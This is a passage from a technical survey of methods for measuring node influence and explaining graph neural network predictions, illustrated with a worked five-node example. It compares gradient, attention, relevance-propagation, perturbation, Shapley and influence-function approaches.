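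The copies take more memory. Sixteen clusters increased the number of nodes in Cora about eightfold, and 128 clusters almost 29-fold. For gradients, the copies guarantee the same results as separate passes. The results matched less closely in tests with GNNExplainer, a method that uses gradients to search for the important parts of a graph. Even with complete copies in eight clusters, 72% of its explanations contained a node whose score changed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GNNExplainer starts its search from random values, so two ordinary runs might differ by a similar amount.

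Storing the whole Jacobian between all pairs of nodes also takes a lot of memory. For Cora, the derivatives of all class scores would fill a table of about 74 billion entries, or 294 gigabytes at four bytes each. Bamberger and colleagues found that graphs with more than about 256 nodes could exceed the 24 gigabytes of their graphics card. They therefore sample the Jacobian, keeping each target, input feature and output component with a fixed probability and masking the rest. This multiplies the table's size by the product of the probabilities. On Cora they kept a fifth of the targets and a fifth of the features, or 4% of the table. On two graphs with more than 22,000 nodes each, they kept 1% of the targets.

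They never sampled the source nodes, because doing so biased their results and saved no computation. Their estimates varied little between random samples, but these were averages over whole graphs, and the score for a single source is more sensitive to the choice of sample. In the example, if the sample of features contained only the third word, every node would get an influence of zero at t.

### Gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients

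A plain gradient explanation uses the derivatives as they are. Input times gradient multiplies each feature by its derivative and adds the results for each node. With m for the margin at the target, the contribution of source u is

$$c_u=\sum_j x_{u,j}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_{u,j}}$$

where $x_{u,j}$ is the j-th feature of u. The sum keeps its sign, so a node can count for or against the predicted class.

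Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input with a chosen baseline, such as a graph whose features are all zero. It moves the features of all nodes from the baseline x′ to their actual values x in a straight line, and averages the derivatives along the way:

$$c_u=\sum_j (x_{u,j}-x'_{u,j})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_{u,j}}\big(x'+s(x-x')\big)\,ds$$

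The contributions of all nodes add up to the margin at the actual input minus the margin at the baseline. In a linear model the derivatives are the same everywhere, so with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same result as input times gradient.

In the example, the gradient at each node is the node's random-walk score times w. The node's contribution is therefore that score times w · x, the weighted sum of the node's own words.

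| Node | Random-walk score | Gradient of the margin at t | Sum of absolute values | Words | w · x | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 13/36 | (39/36, −13/36, 0) | 52/36 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| a | 10/36 | (30/36, −10/36, 0) | 40/36 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −10/36 |
| b | 7/36 | (21/36, −7/36, 0) | 28/36 | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | +21/36 |
| c | 3/36 | (9/36, −3/36, 0) | 12/36 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | +9/36 |
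| d | 3/36 | (9/36, −3/36, 0) | 12/36 | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | −3/36 |

The contributions add up to 17/36, the margin at node t. Node t ranks first by gradient size, and node a ranks second. By contribution, node b is the main reason for the prediction, node c supports it, nodes a and d count against it, and node t contributes nothing.

The gradient and the contribution differ because they describe different changes. Adding the first word to t would raise the margin by 39/36, but t's actual features add nothing to it. A node's contribution is the amount the margin would fall if the node's features became zero while all the links stayed in place. In this linear model, a source's gradient does not depend on its words, so c and d still tie.

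A baseline other than zero is sometimes more appropriate. If the baseline gave every node the average features of the five nodes, (2/5, 2/5, 3/5), then w · x′ would be 4/5. The contribution of t would change from 0 to −10.4/36 because, compared with an average node, t lacks a word that would have favoured A. The contributions would then add up to a different quantity, the margin minus 4/5.

### What a non-linear model adds

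When ReLUs switch off some paths, the remaining weights can differ from source to source. Each source then has its own version of w, so c and d can have different gradients even if their positions in the graph are equivalent.

The gradients also depend on the input. Bianchi notes that a linear model has the same Jacobian for every input, while a non-linear model's Jacobian holds at the input used to compute it. Gasteiger and colleagues used the expected influence partly because the exact score depends on many details of the trained model.

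Input times gradient still adds up to the margin in a ReLU network with fixed averaging weights and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). In such a network, multiplying all features by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number and leaves every ReLU in the same state. The derivatives are constant on the straight line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients from zero gives the same contributions as input times gradient.

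Bias terms break this agreement. Suppose a neuron at t registers whether a word occurs in b or c, by computing

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_b-x_c)$$

where $x_b$ and $x_c$ are 1 if the node contains the word and 0 otherwise. When both contain it, the output is 1, but the ReLU is off and a small change to either node makes no difference. The plain gradient and input times gradient are therefore zero for both, even though the output would be 0 without them. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero finds a derivative of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so b and c get 1/2 each.

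Attention adds a further effect. Let $z_k$ be a number that the target v receives from k, $\alpha_k$ the attention weight of k, and $\bar z$ the weighted average. A neighbour u affects the average both through $z_u$ and through the number $e_u$ that determines its attention weight. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar z}{\partial x_u}=\alpha_u\left(\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial x_u}+(z_u-\bar z)\,\frac{\partial e_u}{\partial x_u}\right)$$

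The second term is large when u differs from the neighbours' average, because giving u more attention then changes the result more. A full backward pass includes this term, but treating the attention weights as fixed omits it.

### Multiplying attention along routes

Gradients and contributions score the node where a route starts. In the example, b can pass its words to t in either the first layer or the second, and its contribution of 21/36 covers both routes. Some methods score the routes themselves, or the edges on them.

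GATT computes influence from attention weights. Earlier work usually explained predictions by averaging each edge's attention weight over the layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this average ignores where the edge lies in the computation. They unfold the network into a computation tree with the target at the root. The children of each tree node are the same graph node and its neighbours, one layer earlier, so an edge of the graph can occur several times in the tree.

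For each occurrence, GATT multiplies the attention weight of the edge by all the attention weights between it and the root, and then adds up the results. In a worked case from the paper, an edge into the target has weight 0.25 in the last layer. It also has weight 0.9 in the first layer, but that message must then pass through the target's self-loop, which has weight 0.25. The score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. In matrix form, with A(m) for the attention weights in layer m of L layers, the score of the edge from i to j for target v is

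$$\phi^v_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A(L)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vj}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{ji}$$

where the product is the identity matrix when m = L.

If all the attention weights in the five-node example equalled the plain averaging weights, the edge from b to t would have a GATT score of 1/3 + (1/3)(1/3) = 4/9, and the edge from c to b would have a score of (1/4)(1/3) = 1/12. Averaging the attention weights over layers would give these edges similar scores, 1/3 and 1/4, even though t's last averaging step multiplies everything from c by 1/3. GATT replaces the random walk's equal step probabilities with learned attention weights. It leaves out the weight matrices and feature values, so its scores are never negative and don't show whether an edge supports or opposes the prediction.

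Shin and colleagues tested GATT on seven real graphs. For 100 random targets in each graph, they set the attention coefficient of each edge that could affect the target to zero before the softmax and measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class. They correlated this fall with the edge's score. For two-layer GATs, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.88 for GATT, 0.08 to 0.37 for averaged attention, and about zero for random scores.

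For GATv2, a later variant with a different attention function, the same correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27. GATT still predicted fairly well which edges would change the predicted class. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.73 and 0.997 with two-layer GATv2 models, while averaged attention scored between 0.26 and 0.95. The experiment also does not fully remove an edge, because the softmax turns a coefficient of zero into a positive weight. An edge whose coefficient was negative would gain weight.

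Much of the improvement over averaging comes from counting occurrences. When Shin and colleagues summed the attention weights of all occurrences without multiplying along the route, the correlation for a two-layer GAT on Cora was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for GATT and 0.18 for averaged attention. Multiplication mattered more in deeper networks; on PubMed with three layers, the correlation was 0.42 without it and 0.85 with it. Both variants keep the learned attention weights, so the comparison does not show how well equal weights would do. Random-walk probabilities also favour edges close to the target and shrink along the route, so they might account for part of the result.

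### Passing relevance back along walks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes the weight matrices and features as well. It starts with the output score as the relevance of the target and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. GNN-LRP, which Schnake and colleagues introduced in 2022, records the relevance that flows along each walk, a sequence with one node per layer. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give the share that neuron j at node v passes to neuron i at node u in the layer before:

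$$T=\frac{\Lambda_{uv}\,H_{u,i}\,W^{\uparrow}_{ij}}{\sum_{u',i'}\Lambda_{u'v}\,H_{u',i'}\,W^{\uparrow}_{i'j}}$$

Here $\Lambda_{uv}$ is the weight of u in the average at v, and $H_{u,i}$ is the value of neuron i at u. $W^{\uparrow}$ is the weight matrix with its positive entries multiplied by 1 + γ, so a larger γ gives more weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0 and no bias terms, the relevance scores of all walks from a source node add up to that node's input times gradient.

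In the example with γ = 0, the relevance of a walk is its probability times w · x of its source node. With walks written in the direction of the messages, b–t–t has relevance 12/36, b–b–t and c–b–t have 9/36 each, a–a–t has −6/36, a–t–t has −4/36 and d–b–t has −3/36. The three walks that begin at t have relevance zero. The relevances add up to 17/36, as the contributions do, but they also show that b acts slightly more through the first layer (12/36) than through the second (9/36).

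The number of walks to each target grows exponentially with depth, so checking all of them soon becomes impossible. Nine walks are easy to list, but if every node averages over ten nodes, a two-layer network has 100 walks to each target and a six-layer network has a million.

The relevance of a route through individual neurons is a product with one factor per layer, which lets Xiong and colleagues avoid the enumeration. For each neuron at each node, the search stores only the best continuation to the output, because the earlier part of the route doesn't affect which continuation is best. This is the max-product algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable sequence in a Markov chain. The time needed to find the single best route grows linearly with the number of layers and quadratically with both the number of nodes and the number of neurons per node.

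The shortcut requires non-negative factors, because two negative factors could turn a poor continuation into a good one. The first algorithm, EMP-neu, therefore searches by absolute value and then discards the routes whose relevance is negative. To find the next-best route, it groups the remaining routes by the layer in which they first differ from the best one and searches each group, reusing most of the earlier calculations. EMP-neu is guaranteed to find the routes with the highest relevance if the search continues long enough. When γ was at least 0.2, more than half of the routes it found had positive relevance.

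A walk between nodes is harder to find, because its relevance is a sum over many routes through neurons, and many weak routes can outweigh a single strong one. The second algorithm, AMP-ave, approximates this sum by averaging over neurons when it chooses the next node, but it still uses the original values to calculate the relevance it passes on. The approximation works well when the neurons at a node divide their relevance in similar ways. AMP-ave was generally accurate when γ was at least 0.2 and inaccurate when γ was 0, judged against exhaustive searches on four small datasets. Xiong and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee for it.

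On a simulated epidemic with 1,000 people and a four-layer network, AMP-ave found the top walk in 0.14 seconds, while an exhaustive search would take an estimated 10¹¹ seconds or more, which is over 3,000 years. However, both algorithms return only walks with positive relevance. In the example, the top three walks would be b–t–t, b–b–t and c–b–t, with a total relevance of 30/36. They would omit the 13/36 that a and d contribute against the prediction, so the prediction for t would look much more secure than its margin of 17/36 justifies.

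### Explaining a linear copy of the model

Contributions are easy to read off a linear model, so one option is to train a linear copy of the network and explain the copy. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) trains an SGC, a linear network like the one in the example, to reproduce the original network's class probabilities on all nodes. This requires the original network's outputs but not its weights or gradients. The copy is trained once and then used to explain every target.

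The class scores Z of target v in the copy are a sum with one term per source, plus a constant b:

$$Z_v=\sum_u \big(\tilde A^L\big)_{vu}\,X_u\,\Theta+b$$

Here $\tilde A$ contains the symmetric averaging weights of the GCN, $X_u$ the features of u, and Θ the trained weights. Each term is a random-walk weight times a linear score of the source's own words, as in the table of contributions above. FastDnX, the faster of the paper's two methods, turns each term into a number by taking its dot product with $Z_v-b$. In a two-class model where the scores of A and B are equal and opposite, as they could be in the example, this ranks the nodes by input times gradient, in the order b, c, t, d, a. FastDnX requires no backward pass, so gradients can't mix. Pereira and colleagues report speeds up to 65,000 times that of GNNExplainer.

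With more classes, adding the same amount to all class scores changes the dot products but not the probabilities, so training the copy doesn't determine that amount. A margin would avoid this problem because the amount cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

The other method, DnX, looks for non-negative node weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each node's features by its weight and chooses the weights that bring the copy's class scores closest to the original scores. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the smallest possible difference, but several sets of weights may achieve it. In the five-node example, weights of 2/3 on b and 1/3 on c reproduce the margin exactly, since (2/3)(21/36) + (1/3)(9/36) = 17/36. But so do weights of 5/6 on b and 1/6 on d, although d counts against A.

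Both methods explain the copy, so their value for the original model depends on how closely the copy matches it. Pereira and colleagues call an explanation faithful if applying it to the graph leaves the prediction nearly unchanged, even with small errors in the features. They prove that the average change in the original model's output is at most the bound for the copy plus 2α, where α is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. The factor of 2 appears because the models can differ by up to α on the full graph and by up to α again on the graph with the explanation applied. If α is 0.1, the original model's output could change by 0.2 even when the copy's output does not change.

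The bound requires α to hold for the masked and disturbed graphs too, but training matches the two models only on the original graph, and a small error there doesn't guarantee a small error on the others. For example, if linked documents tend to contain the same words, a network that uses only the target's own words and a copy that averages over its neighbours can make nearly identical predictions. The copy would then assign influence to neighbours that the original network never used, and the difference would show only on graphs where the neighbours' words had changed.

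## Measuring influence by changing or removing nodes

The most direct way to find out how much the prediction for t depends on b is to change b and run the trained model again. This requires no derivatives, so it works for features that can't change gradually, and it measures the effect of a large change instead of extrapolating from a tiny one. One can give b different words, remove all its words, delete it from the graph, or delete it and retrain the model. The choice matters even in the five-node example, where deleting node a changes the margin at t more than three times as much as removing its words.

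### From changed words to a retrained model

The mildest intervention replaces a node's features with other values that could occur in the data. It tests whether the prediction depended on b having its own words rather than another document's. The links stay the same, and so do the averaging weights unless the network uses attention. The result depends on the replacement. Giving b the words of c leaves the margin at 17/36, because w · x is 3 for both, but giving it the words of d lowers the margin to −11/36.

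Setting all features of b to zero measures what its words add compared with an empty document. The margin falls by 21/36, from 17/36 to −4/36, so the prediction changes to B. This drop equals b's input times gradient. Since the links stay in place, t still divides its sum by three, and c and d still send their words through b. Zero is also not always neutral, because a network can learn to treat the absence of a word as evidence.

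Deleting b and its edges shows what the model would predict without the document in the graph. The margin falls further, to −1/2. Of the total fall of 35/36, b's own words account for 21/36. Another 6/36 comes from c and d, which lose their only route to t. The remaining 8/36 comes from a, whose weight in the result rises from 10/36 to 18/36 because t now averages over two nodes.

When a is deleted, this reweighting affects the margin more than the loss of a's word does. Zeroing a raises the margin to 27/36, whereas deleting it raises the margin to 11/8, or 49.5/36. Less than a third of the increase from deletion comes from losing a's word. Most of the rest comes from b, whose weight rises from 7/36 to 13.5/36.

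| Source | First two words swapped | Words set to zero | Node deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 17/36 | 17/36 | not defined |
| a | 57/36 | 27/36 | 49.5/36 |
| b | −11/36 | −4/36 | −18/36 |
| c | 5/36 | 8/36 | 10/36 |
| d | 29/36 | 20/36 | 26/36 |

The table gives the margin at t after each change, as the score of A minus the score of B. Each column is the exact answer to a different question, so none is the "true" effect. Zeroing keeps the averaging weights fixed, which suits questions about the evidence in a document's words. Deletion keeps the averaging rule but lets the weights change, which suits questions about what the model would predict if the document didn't exist. The drops in the margin from zeroing each node in turn add up to 17/36, the margin itself. The drops from deleting a, b, c and d add up to only 0.5/36, so deletion effects can't serve as shares of the prediction.

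Deleting the node and retraining is the strongest intervention, and it shows whether a model built without the node would make the same prediction. Retraining can change every weight in the network, and random variation between training runs adds to the difference. Li and colleagues also point out that if the node had never existed, other nodes might have had different labels. Instead of retraining with the old labels, they keep the old model, because they expect the message-spreading patterns it has learned to be relatively stable.

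### Learning which edges to keep

Changing one node at a time misses joint effects. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an edge that matters only when another path exists to complete a cycle. Its method searches for a small subgraph that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It does this by maximising the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph, which amounts to making the model as certain as possible given only that subgraph.

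The number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the number of edges, so the method gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strengths by gradient descent. The trained model stays fixed. With $A_c$ for the links that can affect the target, M for a matrix of adjustable numbers and σ for a function that maps them to values between 0 and 1, the method minimises

$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big)$$

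where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, X contains the features and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. One penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps the explanation small, and another pushes each strength towards 0 or 1. At the end, the method drops the weakest edges. A simplifying step in its derivation assumes that the objective is convex, which is false for neural networks, but Ying and colleagues found that the search often reached a good local minimum.

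In the example, suppose the mask scales the messages but leaves the averaging weights unchanged. Without a penalty on size, the best mask then keeps t–b and b–c, and removes t–a and b–d. This raises the margin from 17/36 to 30/36. The explanation omits the evidence for B in a and d because removing it increases the model's confidence in A.

If the mask also changes the averaging weights, the same two edges give a margin of 7/4. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) argues that a mask on edge weights should affect the normalisation as well as the messages. Completely masking an edge is then equivalent to deleting it, so designing a mask also involves choosing between zeroing and deleting.

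GNNExplainer can also learn a mask for the features. Multiplying a feature by a number near zero would miss features whose important values are already close to zero, so the method replaces masked features with values drawn at random from the data. The model receives $Z+(X-Z)\odot F$, where $X$ contains the original features, $Z$ the random values, and $F$ the feature mask. The mask shows which features matter across the chosen subgraph, but not in which node they matter.

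The search starts over for each target, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass. The number of edge strengths depends on the neighbourhood that can reach the target rather than on the whole graph, so the method remains practical on large graphs when these neighbourhoods are small. It outputs a set of edges and words, so scoring nodes requires another rule for dividing each edge's importance between the two nodes it connects.

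### Averaging over sets of removed nodes

Shapley values can score the nodes in a trained model's input as well as training data. The nodes are then the players in a game and the model's output is the payout. Each node gets a signed score that takes joint effects into account. If v(S) is the margin when only the nodes in S are present, and there are n players, the score of node i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

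*GraphSVX* (2021) explains that the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the output with all nodes present minus the output with none, a node that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable nodes get equal scores, and a node's score for a sum of two games is the sum of its scores for each game. By the first condition, the scores add up to the prediction itself only if the output with no nodes present is zero.

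The Shapley formula does not determine how to treat absent nodes. Setting their words to zero in the linear example makes each node add the same amount to every set, so its Shapley value again equals its input times gradient, which is 21/36 for b. Removing absent nodes from the graph instead, while always keeping t, gives values of about 44.0/36 for b, 3.9/36 for c, −5.5/36 for d and −25.5/36 for a. Both sets of scores add up to 17/36, but b's score is more than twice as large in the second. Averaging over sets makes the deletion effects add up, but it does not establish whether deletion is the right intervention.

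In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) give absent nodes the graph's average features and keep all the links. They avoid deleting nodes because networks trained on particular structures, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated pieces of those structures. At t, replacing b's features with the average leaves a margin of 1.6/36, so the prediction stays A, whereas zeroing b changes it to B.

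They also compute interactions, which measure how much two nodes add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. Starting from a graph containing only t, adding c alone has no effect on the margin, because c then has no route to t. Adding b alone raises the margin by 54/36, and adding both raises it by 63/36. The extra 9/36 is the interaction between b and c, which a single score per node doesn't show.

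Computing exact Shapley values normally requires running the model on every subset of nodes, so the number of runs doubles with each additional node. Four nodes require only 16 runs, but a molecule with 30 atoms requires about a billion. Muschalik and colleagues reduced this to 7,693 for such a molecule, with exact results. Their method skips interactions between nodes whose messages never reach a common node, because those interactions are zero. It applies to predictions about whole graphs, in networks that combine the node outputs linearly. When the prediction is about a single node, the calculation can skip only the nodes outside that node's receptive field, so a receptive field of 30 nodes still requires about a billion runs.

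Other methods therefore use samples. *GNNShap* (2024), which explains predictions for single nodes, runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear formula to the outputs by weighted least squares. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025) gives this formula as $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 if player i is present and 0 otherwise. The fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and their accuracy depends on the number of sets sampled.

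### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods rely on the model's output for graphs that may differ from any in its training data. A prediction can then change because important evidence is missing or because the model behaves erratically on an unfamiliar input. This problem especially affects Shapley values, since many of the node sets used to compute them leave only a few nodes of the neighbourhood intact.

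*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to masking itself. Multiplying a message by a number ρ below 1 removes information but also shortens the message, so later layers receive smaller inputs than usual. If the masked edge carries a share η of the total squared length of a layer's messages, that total falls by a share $(1-\rho^2)\eta$. With ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, it falls by 15%. Luo and colleagues call this effect "Scale Drift" and found that it often grew from layer to layer. It appeared even when they masked a graph according to the known correct explanation, so poor explanations can't be its only cause.

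However, masking a message makes the result larger when that message cancels part of another. In the example, masking a's message raises t's score after the first layer from 2/3 to 1.

NICE replaces the lost part of each message with noise of the same length. If m is the original message and ε points in a random direction but is as long as m, the altered message is

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

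The message goes from pure noise at ρ = 0 to intact at ρ = 1, with the same expected squared length throughout. The method looks for small values of ρ that still preserve the predicted class, using 16 noise samples by default and penalising settings whose results vary between samples. It then gradually raises ρ from 0 to these values and scores each edge by how much restoring its message helps the prediction along the way, much as integrated gradients does with features.

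On eight molecular benchmarks with known explanatory edges, Luo and colleagues report that the method exceeded the strongest earlier one by an average of 8.67% in recall, the share of those edges it found. They also compared noise with masking, using the same edge scores for both. On a task about counting rings, when they kept the correct edges, the loss in the predicted class was 0.57 with masking and 0.02 with noise. But when they kept random edges, the loss with noise was still only 0.04. A small loss is therefore weak evidence that the important edges were kept, since the model could make nearly the same prediction from random ones.

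Noise also solves only part of the problem, because a message of normal length can still point in a direction that did not occur during training. NICE scores edges in predictions about whole graphs, so it would need to be adapted and retested before it could score the influence of b on t.

### One score for a node's effect on all the others

Some users care less about t than about which nodes matter most across the graph. For this purpose, Li and colleagues delete node r, keep the trained model g, and add up the changes in all other predictions:

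$$F(r)=\sum_{i\neq r}\big\lVert g(G)_i-g(G_{-r})_i\big\rVert_1$$

Here $g(G)_i$ is the list of class probabilities for node i, and $G_{-r}$ is the graph without node r. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers, computing every score by brute force took between about 9 and 41 hours, depending on the neural network. NORA estimates all the scores with one forward and one backward pass in under a minute, not counting tuning time.

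NORA divides the effect of a deletion into three parts. The neighbours of r no longer receive its messages, their averaging weights change because they have lost a link, and their own altered vectors then change the messages that they send on. The combined estimate is

$$F(r)\approx\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\hat d_r^{\,L-1-l}\,\frac{d_r}{d_r+\beta}\left\lVert\Big(f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_r^{(l)}}\Big)\odot h_r^{(l)}\right\rVert_p+k\,\Delta_r$$

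where f is the sum of the predictions for all nodes and $d_r$ is here the number of links of r, without the self-loop. The expression inside the norm multiplies the vector of r in each layer by a derivative, as input times gradient does with the features, and gives more weight to classes with high predicted probabilities. The fraction with β corrects for the part of r's effect that runs through its own later vectors. The factor $\hat d_r$ is slightly below 1 and passes the effect on through the layers. $\Delta_r$ estimates the change in the averaging weights from the numbers of links alone, and k sets its importance.

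NORA adds up the changes at different nodes before taking the size of the total, so that it needs only a single backward pass. This is accurate if a deletion pushes all predictions in the same direction, but otherwise the changes cancel. Deleting t in the example lowers the lead of A over B at a by 1.08 and raises it at b, c and d by 0.83 in total. The sizes of these changes add up to 1.91, but adding the changes before taking the size gives only 0.26. NORA also assumes that all nodes have similar positions and functions, and treats attention weights as if they depended only on the numbers of links.

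Despite these shortcuts, the correlation with the brute-force scores was between 0.86 and 0.96 for node classification on four citation graphs. On two Twitter graphs it was 0.95 and 0.85. But much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the model. For a GCN, $\Delta_r$ alone had a correlation of 0.927 on PubMed, the same as the full method, and 0.952 on ogbn-arxiv, where the full method had 0.956. On one of the Twitter graphs, $\Delta_r$ alone reached only 0.63. A node's total influence in the citation graphs thus depends largely on how many links it and its neighbours have, which would not be enough to distinguish c from d at t.

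The reported speed also leaves out the time needed for tuning. Li and colleagues tuned settings such as β and k on 10% of the true scores, and computing these by brute force takes up most of the total time on large graphs. For the slowest network on ogbn-arxiv, this would take about four hours, a tenth of the 41 hours needed for all the scores. Brute-force scores are fairly stable across architectures, with average correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, and changing only the size of the hidden vectors made even less difference. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* reuses NORA's node scores to estimate the influence of edges.

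### Estimating the effect of retraining

Chen and colleagues derived their estimate of the effect of retraining for SGC, whose training loss is convex. Deleting node i changes the averaged feature vectors of nearby nodes from $z_j$ to $z'_j$. They treat each such change as removing a training example with the old vector and adding one with the new vector and the same label. With N labelled nodes, loss ℓ and weights θ, the estimated change in the weights is

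$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\Big[\nabla\ell(z_i,y_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla\ell(z_j,y_j)-\nabla\ell(z'_j,y_j)\big)\Big]$$

The first term appears only if i has a label, and the sum runs over the other labelled nodes. Each gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss on one example changes with the weights. The matrix H measures the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights move in response to these gradients.

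Chen and colleagues retrained the model after individual deletions and compared the actual change in total loss with the estimate. The rank correlations ranged from 0.847 to 0.981. Their bound on the error is smaller when training penalises large weights more strongly and when the deletion changes fewer vectors. The effect of deleting a hub is therefore likely to be harder to estimate than the effect of deleting a node with few connections.

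Most graph networks do not have a convex loss, and two training runs can end with different weights even on the same graph. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* therefore estimates what happens when training continues from the existing weights after an edge changes, with a penalty for moving far from them. The estimate accounts for changes in the weights and in the paths that messages take, and it covers added and deleted edges. On Cora with a four-layer GCN, the correlations between estimated and actual effects were 0.88 for the validation loss, 0.94 for a measure of how much information from distant nodes is retained, and 0.95 for the differences between the vectors of linked nodes. The correlations for an earlier method, based partly on the work of Chen and colleagues, were 0.49, 0.09 and 0.14.

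The comparison favours the new method because each method was tested against its own definition of the actual effect. The earlier method was tested against full retraining from the same starting weights, and the new one against continued training with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their old values. The effect of this penalised training is easier to predict, so the new method's high correlations do not show that it could predict full retraining equally well.

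In the same experiment, the effect of an edge edit through the new weights was almost uncorrelated with its effect through the altered routes (correlations between −0.09 and 0.01). An edge that matters a great deal when the model runs may therefore hardly matter in training, and the reverse. These measurements concern the graph as a whole, but they give no reason to expect that retraining without b would show how the existing model uses b to classify t.

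In *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs*, Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025) instead retrain the model on many subsets of the nodes. They test each model in two ways to separate a node's contribution to training from its messages at test time. If they train without the node but restore it for the test, the change in output reflects only its contribution to training. If they also leave it out of the test, the change includes the effect of removing its messages. The measured output can be accuracy or the margin at a single target such as t.

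The comparison includes leave-one-out scores, which delete one node from the full graph, Shapley values, Banzhaf values and datamodels. A Banzhaf value is the average output over random subsets that contain the node minus the average over those that don't, so each trained model helps to score every node. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of nodes present. Banzhaf values and datamodels gave clearly better results than the other methods. Leave-one-out scores can make a useful node appear worthless when a similar one remains in the graph. Influence functions have the same weakness because at best they reproduce the leave-one-out score.

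Most of the highest-ranked nodes had labels, but some unlabelled nodes had more influence than many labelled ones. Random differences between training runs add noise to the scores. Antonelli and Bojchevski cite a proof that Banzhaf values tolerate more of this noise than any related measure before the ranking changes. The study took more than 2,500 hours of computing, but they found that much less computing can still give accurate estimates.

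## Comparing influence scores with gradient and perturbation explanations

Different influence methods can rank the same nodes very differently. In the five-node example, the rank correlation between the two-step walk scores and the absolute contributions is about −0.15. It is this low only because t falls from first place to last, and among the other four nodes the correlation is 0.74. A correlation doesn't measure which ranking explains the prediction better. To test that, researchers remove or keep the nodes, edges or words that a method ranks highest and measure how the output changes. In these tests, gradient explanations came first in one benchmark but did no better than an empty explanation in another.

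### A common test

A fair comparison uses the same trained model, targets and number of nodes for every method. It also removes nodes the same way, because zeroing a node's features and deleting the node affect the margin differently. Random order, hop distance and personalised PageRank can serve as baselines. Random order shows how much removing arbitrary nodes changes the output. The other two show how well a method could do from the graph alone, without the trained weights.

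Some methods score edges, so their scores must be converted to node scores before a test on nodes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives each node the average score of its edges, as do Pereira and colleagues. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) divides each edge's score equally between its two nodes. The choice of conversion can change the ranking. If the edge t–b had a score of 1 and the other edges had 0, averaging would give 1/2 to t, which has two edges, and 1/3 to b, which has three. Dividing the edge's score would give both nodes 1/2.

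The table below shows the results of the common test on t. For each ranking, it gives the margin after zeroing the top two nodes and the margin after zeroing all the other nodes. Where c and d tie, c comes before d.

| Ranking | Order | First two zeroed | Only first two kept | Nodes zeroed until the class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step walk, or size of gradient | t, a, b, c, d | 27/36 | −10/36 | 4 |
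| Personalised PageRank | t, b, a, c, d | −4/36 | 21/36 | 2 |
| Absolute contribution | b, a, c, d, t | 6/36 | 11/36 | 1 |
| Signed contribution | b, c, t, d, a | −13/36 | 30/36 | 1 |
| Average over random pairs | – | 10.2/36 | 6.8/36 | – |

With a single node, zeroing the walk's first choice, t, changes nothing, while zeroing the largest contributor, b, changes the prediction to B. But with two nodes, personalised PageRank does better than absolute contribution on both tests, even though it ignores the words. Node a makes the second-largest contribution, but it counts against A, so removing it partly cancels the effect of removing b.

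Signed contribution does best, but it ranks node a last, so a short list of its top nodes would omit the main evidence for B. Hop distance ties nodes a and b for second place. Three of the ten possible pairs change the class when zeroed, so a method could pick one of them by luck, and a benchmark needs many targets.

### What the measures reward

Fidelity has two forms. One removes the explanation and the other keeps only the explanation. Rathee and colleagues call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With G for the graph, G′ for the explanation and f for the probability of the predicted class, they are

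$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(G)-f(G\setminus G') \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(G)-f(G')$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction gets much worse when the explanation is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the prediction holds up when only the explanation is kept. In the linear example, the two tests are equivalent if they zero nodes and measure the margin, because the two margins in each row of the table add up to 17/36, so a ranking that does well on one test also does well on the other. This is no longer true if the tests delete nodes instead. Deleting b lowers the margin to −18/36, and keeping only t and b raises it to 54/36.

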